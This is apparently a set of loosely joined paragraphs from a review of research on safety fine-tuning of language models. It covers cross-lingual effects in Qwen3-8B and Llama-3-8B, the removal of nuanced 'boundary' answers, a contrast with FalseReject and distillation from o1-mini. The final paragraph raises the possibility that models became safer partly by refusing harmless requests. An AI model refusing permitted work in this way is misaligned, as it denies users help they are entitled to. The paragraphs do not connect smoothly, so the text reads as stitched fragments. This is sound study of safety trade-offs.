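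The effects on languages missing from the training data varied. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave an invalid answer to 87% of the Swahili prompts. Training made it more fluent in Swahili, and unsafe answers increased as invalid ones decreased. Some of the apparent loss of safety was therefore a gain in ability, since incoherent answers provide little harmful help. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in both Swahili and Javanese after training.

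Removing the boundary answers made Llama and Qwen safer than before training and reduced Gemma's loss of safety. The researchers suggest that careful discussions of dangerous subjects make it harder for a model to distinguish what it should answer from what it should refuse. But removing these answers also cut the training data by more than 40%, so the models may have lost less safety because they trained on fewer examples. Training on an equally small random sample of all the answers would test this.

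This advice seems to conflict with FalseReject, which trains models on the kind of careful, nuanced answer that the multilingual study removed. The difference may be due to the prompts, since FalseReject pairs nuanced answers with harmless requests that look dangerous, while the multilingual study used prompts designed to draw out unsafe behaviour. A model that learns to discuss a request carefully instead of refusing it may well do the same with requests it should refuse.

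A small model trained to copy o1-mini has to learn o1-mini's style as well as its judgement, which may be one reason mathematics scores fell even when the training answers were simple refusals. The researchers measured unsafe answers and mathematical ability but not false refusals, so the models trained on simple refusals may have become safer partly by refusing more harmless requests.
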